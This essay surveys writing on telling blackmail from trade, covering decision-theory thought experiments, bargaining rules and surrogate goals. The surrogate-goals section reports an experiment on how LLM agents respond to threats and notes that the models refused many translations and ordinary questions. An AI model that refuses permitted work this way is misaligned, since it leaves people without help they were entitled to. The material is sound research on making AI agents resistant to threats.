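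Nesov called this a satisfactory reduction and preferred it to his own hypothesis, that blackmail is what a judgement against cooperating feels like. He said he had been trying to avoid relying on the status quo and Schelling points, which he found about as confusing as blackmail. The ultimatum game made "defection" less vague and preserved the reason for caring about the status quo, because a player has to judge whether a split is fair.

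The reduction leaves open which splits to reject, and that is most of the difficulty. The rules of the game determine only what happens after a rejection, and a player who just compares payoffs will accept anything above zero. An ordinary sense of fairness does not identify blackmail either. The Baron is effectively proposing that the Countess take 90 out of 200, and few people would turn down 45% in an ultimatum game. She objects because 100 of the 200 was hers before he threatened her.

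### Extortion as a decision tree

Armstrong later drew the problem as a decision tree in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter either lets the default happen or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, he either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong requires four things for extortion:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
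- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default.
- The carried-out threat is worse for the victim than the default.

Armstrong relied on the last condition to separate extortion from trade, because negotiators constantly threaten to walk away. But this condition is redundant for any threat that could work. The victim will give in only if she prefers surrender to the threat being carried out. If she also prefers the default to surrender, she must prefer the default to the threat being carried out. The distinction therefore rests on whether surrender is worse for her than the default, which depends on what the default is.

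For example, suppose the owner of the MacGuffin threatens not to sell it for less than £900, although he would really take £500. The table lists the threatener's gain first.

| Outcome | Baron | Owner, if the default is no sale | Owner, if the default is a sale at £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 491, 500 |
| Victim or buyer surrenders | 10, −10 | 891, 100 | 891, 100 |
| Threat carried out | −100, −100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
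| Threatener backs down | 0, 0 | 491, 500 | 491, 500 |

The Baron meets all four conditions, and so does the owner if the default is a sale at £500. If the default is no sale, the same demand does not make the owner an extorter, because a buyer who pays £900 is still £100 better off.

Real disputes are often about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the blockade, Armstrong suggests, the default may have been nuclear war, and hardly anything counts as extortion compared with that. In a dispute over a pay cut, a union can appeal to the company's tradition of decent pay, and the managers can argue that the default is for the company to make a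 profit. If two people will die unless they trade food for water, it is unclear whether the default can be no trade, since neither would ever allow that.

Armstrong's hardest example is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back to the couple for a lot of money. This is plainly blackmail. In a variation, the couple strayed into a picture of somebody else, and he charges them a reasonable fee to suppress it. He might also hang around places where such couples meet, hoping for extra income. Or he might have no such plan, but photographers who work elsewhere go out of business, leaving only those like him.

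A negotiator can exploit the uncertainty by presenting the harm as something that will happen by default and himself as the person trying to prevent it. He might say, for example, that he has no objection to your terms but is not sure he can control his army when it arrives. A commenter on Nesov's post had described a similar trick, in which a blackmailer claims to have discovered somebody else's plan to hurt you and asks for money to stop it.

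Armstrong concluded that norms often create defaults, and that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour to it. He did not treat extortion as always unfair. On some views of the default, many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion for fair treatment. His conclusion is reasonable for people who share a legal system or customs, but it helps much less when parties disagree about the norms themselves, as the two sides did over Cuba.

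### The effects of being known to pay

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed separating extortion from trade by looking at what other people believe about you. You are better off if extorters know that you won't respond to them, and better off if traders know that you will. Someone objected that this counterfactual was just another word for the default. The commenter replied that the relevant question was how your own behaviour, or other people's beliefs about it, would change the outcome, not what would have happened if the extorter had decided not to extort. On this view, norms matter only insofar as they affect those beliefs.

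The same test came up in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Implicit extortion* (2018). Christiano describes a manipulator who can take actions that hurt both himself and his target, and who wants the target to pay him, leak information or do him some other favor. He can extort the target explicitly, by announcing a threat, or implicitly, by punishing the target for not complying and letting it learn from experience. Christiano thought reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards and penalties, were particularly susceptible to implicit extortion.

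One commenter there saw no clear line between extortion and trade, since people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they refused. The commenter asked how to classify three demands: $5 for a hamburger, $60 to stop someone from putting a lock on your storage unit, and a daily tip without which the barista might make your latte with a little less care. The test easily classifies the first two. People who know that you buy hamburgers will offer you hamburgers, and people who know that you pay to keep locks off your storage unit will come to put locks on it. The classification of the tip depends on how much care the barista would take for a customer known never to tip.

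A participant in the 2010 thread had already reasoned this way, arguing that if you pay blackmailers, they will spend their resources digging up dirt on you, while traders you buy from will spend theirs acquiring things you want. On this view, the distinction comes from what you want the other party to do, not from a baseline in the offer. Nesov's "current guess" is similar, since it depends on whether the victim's policy makes an unwelcome situation less probable.

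Haggling is harder for the test. Suppose the MacGuffin's owner knows the buyer's policy and will take any price above £9 rather than lose the sale.

| Buyer's known policy | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pays anything below £1,000 | £999 | £1 |
| Refuses to pay more than £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Refuses to pay more than £100 | £100 | £900 |
| Refuses to buy at any price | No sale | £0 |

A buyer known to refuse £999 does much better than one known to pay it, so the demand for £999 looks like extortion. But a buyer known to refuse £500 does better still, and against this owner, being known to refuse helps the buyer at almost every price above £9. If the owner is also known to refuse anything below £500, a buyer who holds out for £100 gets nothing, and a demand for £500 no longer looks like extortion.

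Cunningham had run into this problem in 2013, before he turned to dividing a surplus. He had first suggested that a commitment is blackmail if it makes you wish you had already visibly committed to not giving in to it. Armstrong replied that every example he had come up with fitted that definition. Another commenter later made a similar point about wishes, saying he would like people who trade with him not to commit to taking 90% of the gains, but would also like them not to commit to taking 10%.

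One possible repair is to compare giving in to a demand with being known to refuse everything the person making it might propose. The Countess loses 10 by paying the Baron and would lose nothing if he knew she would never pay him, so his demand is still blackmail. The buyer gains £1 by paying £999 and would gain nothing by refusing every price, so the owner's demand is a trade. This fits ordinary usage better, but an agent that refused all blackmail and accepted all trades would pay the £999, so it would need a separate rule for deciding which terms to reject.

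## Rules for resisting threats, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, much of the work on threats has focused on finding policies that remove the incentive to threaten an agent, rather than on defining blackmail. Such a policy might not need the distinction between threats and trades that Armstrong and others had struggled to draw.

### Refusal as a policy

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher can perfectly predict the behaviour of an AI system that trades on the stock market. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, only a payment of $100 million within a day can stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if the system is sure to pay.

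A system that follows CDT would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it. To solve this, Soares and Fallenstein propose that the system choose a policy instead of a single act. If its policy is never to pay, the researcher keeps the virus locked away.

A system that chooses policies by their causal effects can still be blackmailed if the researcher copied its original code some time ago. In this "retro blackmail", the researcher predicts the system's behavior from the old copy, which the system can no longer affect causally. If the system is certain that the copy would pay, it expects the virus whatever it does. Committing to refuse would then only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid making that commitment. A system using UDT avoids this because it treats its own choice and the copy's as outputs of the same algorithm.

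Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a similar case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. Her computer program will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the victim reasons that if her decision procedure outputs "pay", she will almost certainly get the blackmail letter and lose $1,000, whereas if it outputs "refuse", the letter will almost certainly never come. The victim therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

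FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer rarely mistakes a refuser for a payer. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11%, a refuser loses $1,100 on average, so FDT recommends paying. (The paper prints 0.011%, evidently by mistake.) The calculation is the same as for stubborn Barons, except that the threshold is one in a thousand instead of one in ten.

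An agent who reasons like this does not have to classify a demand before responding, so the Countess could refuse the Baron and still buy from the Merchant. But she needs to know how each visitor's behaviour depends on her policy, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output.

Both papers also apply the word "blackmail" to a case without a threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the trading system $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts what the system will do. The researcher asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will not. The researcher has no power over the scandal and threatens nobody. Under evidential decision theory,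 an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, so the system pays, since a payer who gets the message can be sure there is no scandal. Comparing policies still gives the right answer, which is to refuse, because a payer loses $100.2 million on average and a refuser only $0.6 million.

### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse blackmail "insane". Suppose exposure would ruin you, and a single $1 payment to the blackmailer would prevent it. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

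The two sides can agree on the numbers. If a million people pay in mechanical blackmail and a million refuse, with an error rate of 0.09%, the payers lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in all. Among the refusers, 900 get the letter and lose $1 million each, or $900 million in all. The refusers lose less as a group, but a refuser who gets the letter loses a thousand times as much as a payer. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do in each decision problem, however they came to face it.

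One of FDT's defenders replied that a perfect predictor never blackmails a refuser, so the case in which she does worse is impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible. Another defender argued that the person reading the letter might be only a hypothetical victim the blackmailer is considering, and that her choice determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real and saw no argument that the point was relevant. The second defender's argument is most plausible when the blackmailer predicts the victim's choice by running a detailed simulation, and much less plausible when the blackmailer merely knows her reputation.

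Schwarz prefers to build an agent that follows CDT but has a vengeful streak. If the victim would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, refusing is what he wants, and blackmailers have reason to avoid him. But his pride has to respond to blackmail and not to a high price in an ordinary trade, so the agent still needs a way to tell threats from trades. Schwarz leaves that distinction to the agent's emotions, which Nesov suspected people already use to make it.

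### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Flat refusal causes large losses when a threat arrives anyway, and it prevents deals between people who honestly disagree about what is fair. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a compromise for bargainers. An agent that thinks 100 each is fair might also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, or 96 and 98. These outcomes are unfair to the agent, but they leave the other side with less than its fair 100, so the other side gains nothing by demanding them.

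Yudkowsky's later serial fiction *planecrash* achieves the same effect by randomizing the response. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer wants to keep $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, which leaves him with slightly less than $5 on average. She averages about $3.33, whereas refusing would get her nothing. If he wants to keep $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

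Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong writer, extended the rule to threats in 2024. One of his examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if you yield and −100 in a crash, and a fair arrangement would give each of you 2. If you yield with probability p, he averages

5p − 100(1 − p),

which is below 2 as long as p is below about 0.971. You can therefore yield 97% of the time and leave him with 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85. He would have done better to cooperate, and you crash only 3% of the time.

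The Countess could use this rule against the Baron. If his fair gain is 0, she can pay nine times in ten, and he still loses 1 on average. Each threat then costs her 19 on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. But once the Merchant has arrived, his payoffs are the same as the Baron's. To buy from him every time, she has to decide that his fair gain is at least 10. She no longer needs to call either demand a threat, but she needs to know each man's fair gain, which depends on what would have happened if he had stayed away.

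Samin's advice for other cases depends more openly on this distinction. He recommends treating a "stone", a player whose behaviour is fixed, like any other threatener, because people who give way to stones will face more of them. A critic pointed out that drivers should swerve to avoid a boulder. Samin agreed about natural boulders, but not about those that somebody created, or turned himself into, to exploit people who swerve. The right response to a boulder can therefore depend on how it came to be there. He also agreed that a lender who will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage is not threatening you, provided that repossession is in the lender's interest anyway. This is close to the 2010 suggestion of asking what the other party would do if he thought you did not respond to incentives.

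Random rejection may not deter unfair offers if the proposer can make another offer. Suppose the responder accepts a 9:1 split of $10 half the time, and after a rejection the proposer offers 5:5, which she accepts. He averages $7, more than the $5 he would get by offering an even split at the start. Samin suggested rejecting all the early offers and randomising only whether to accept the last one. A commenter objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as another deal falling through, and knew of no strategy that allows for this without being exploitable.

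### Whether refusal is itself a threat

Game theorists often define a threat as an announcement that, if someone does a certain thing, you will respond in a way that hurts you both. By this definition, a responder who says she will reject $4 one time in six is making a threat, and so is a Countess who announces that she will never pay.

A real threat makes sense only if it changes the other person's behaviour, but this does not distinguish it from the responder's policy, because rejecting $4 also leaves her worse off unless it changes what people offer her. A better distinction is that her policy still allows the proposer to get his fair share, whereas the Baron's policy leaves the Countess worse off than she would have been without him. This distinction works only for people who already agree on what is fair.

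The threatener can also copy the refuser's strategy. He can ignore her reasons for refusing, as she ignores his reasons for making a threat, and threaten everyone who would lose less by paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the target refuses and give up, but it seems just as plausible that the target sees that the threatener has committed to the threat and pays. The essay finds no obvious solution.

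Those who expect refusal to win look for asymmetries that favour targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion destroys value overall, so agents who don't know which side they will be on have a reason to discourage it. An updateless agent might go further and decline to threaten anyone even when it would profit, because it could just as easily have been the target. That argument works only if the agent's choice is strongly correlated with other agents' choices. Targets can also cooperate with one another, although each would prefer to leave the burden to the others. Critics of Samin's rule replied that other asymmetries may favour threateners, and nobody in the dispute has shown which matter more.

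A target can also make threats more expensive to carry out by retaliating. In the essay's example, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000. Under Samin's rule, with her fair gain set at 0, Bob can pay slightly less than one time in three. If Bob is certain to retaliate, at a cost of $2,000 to her and $1,000 to himself, pressing the button costs her $2,500 in total, so he can pay about 71% of the time without making her threat profitable. His average loss falls from about $7,000 to $3,900, even though his largest possible loss rises to $11,000.

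### The ROSE value

Some bargaining theorists have tried to build resistance to threats into the definition of a fair division. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, starts from a flaw in an earlier proposal, the CoCo value. Under the CoCo value, two players who can pay each other choose the actions with the highest total payoff and divide it equally. They then adjust the shares by imagining a fight in which each tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. A player who invents a new way to hurt the other would do better in this fight and so get a larger share. For example, a player who acquires an option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500.

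Diffractor argued that a fallback should count only if each player would really want to carry it out once negotiations had failed. The resulting proposal, the ROSE value, is short for "random-order surplus extraction". A coin toss gives one player the initiative. That player chooses an action, assumes the other will respond selfishly, and pays the other just enough to maximise their total payoff instead. What is left is the surplus that the first player can extract. If M is the highest possible total, and S₁ and S₂ are the most that each player can extract, then player 1 receives

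M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

For example, Bob can take a selfish action worth $41 to him and nothing to Alice, or a joint action worth $30 to each of them. Alice can only pay him. The joint action gives the highest total, $60. Alice can extract $60 − $41 = $19 and Bob can extract $41, so those are the amounts they receive. Now suppose Alice also has a device that can cost Bob $100 and is free for her to use.

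| Alice's device | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.50, 50.50 | 19, 41 |
| Hurts Bob whatever he does | 59.50, 0.50 | 19, 41 |
| Hurts Bob only if he acts selfishly | 30, 30 | 24.50, 35.50 |

If Alice uses the device unconditionally, the total and Bob's best selfish payoff both fall by 100, so the difference between them, which is what she can extract, stays at 19. If the device hurts Bob only when he acts selfishly, his best payoff falls to 30 while the total stays at 60, so she can extract 30. The threat therefore gains her $5.50. A device that cost Bob $1,000 would gain her no more, which is a considerable improvement on the CoCo value.

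Conditional threats still benefit the threatener, however, and one reader noted that they are hard to distinguish from conditional payments. Paying Bob $11 to take the joint action changes the gap between his options by the same amount as fining him $11 for the selfish one. The two differ in whether he ends up better or worse off than he would have been without Alice, a comparison Nesov questioned in 2010. Another reader doubted that a bargaining rule should resist every conditional threat. A homeowner who can defend his gold makes stealing it worse for a burglar and changes nothing else, but nobody wants the burglar to ignore this.

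The ROSE value also depends on which moment counts as the start of the negotiation. If a baker has already made a loaf and will otherwise throw it away, the ROSE value gives him about one cent for it. If he calls the customer before spending $1 on ingredients, it gives him $1.01. A later comment described a successor to the ROSE value that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but much of the work on it was unfinished.

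### Surrogate goals

Without changing how it responds to threats, an agent can also reduce the harm when somebody carries one out. Tobias Baumann described this idea in 2017, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested it. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives to an AI agent acting for them, so that threateners can target something harmless. Suppose the Countess appoints an agent that minds the Baron burning 100 of his own money exactly as much as it minds exposure. He can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs him the same as exposing her and is equally likely to get him paid. If the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing.

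The Baron has to believe that the agent really has this goal. He also has reason to prefer the new threat to the old one only if the agent gives in to the old one slightly less often. But the Countess does not have to judge whether his demand is fair or whether he is likely to threaten her, and unlike a commitment to refuse, the arrangement does not leave him worse off.

For the experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each had an ordinary threat, such as spending money to spread rumours about a restaurant, and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount. A successful method would make a model give in to the surrogate threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. The team usually sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared four methods:

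- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on example responses;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals;
- the three-step procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by the time the paper appeared, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. With GPT-3.5, the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused so many translations.

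The team had to adjust the models' starting behaviour to make the test possible. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made any two threats look equivalent. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The team used prompts to encourage more varied responses and to tell the models to ignore pointless threats. The results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but they don't show that it responds sensibly to either.

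Another 1,216 scenarios, in which nobody made a threat, tested whether the models had started trying to stop money from burning. The three-step procedure changed their choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 when they did not. Claude 3 Opus also did much worse on tests of general ability with the simple prompt, mostly because it refused more questions.

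Surrogate goals still require an agent to recognise a threat, since it should care about burning money only when someone is using it as leverage. This distinction is easier to make than Nesov's because the person who sets up the agent chooses the harmless target in advance, and nobody needs to decide whether the demand is extortion or a hard bargain.

### Links to Nesov's post

There is little evidence that Nesov's post directly influenced later work. Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* (2014) links to *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. LessWrong's index page on blackmail and extortion lists Nesov's post alongside those by Armstrong and Samin, but this shows only that they share a subject. Yudkowsky and Soares include Wei Dai and Yudkowsky himself among earlier writers with ideas like theirs, but not Nesov. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Schelling and Ellsberg on threats, but not Nesov.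 *Factors of extortion scenarios* comes closest to his question, observing that extortion has the same payoff structure as trade and that the best attempts to separate them rely on a vague "default option".
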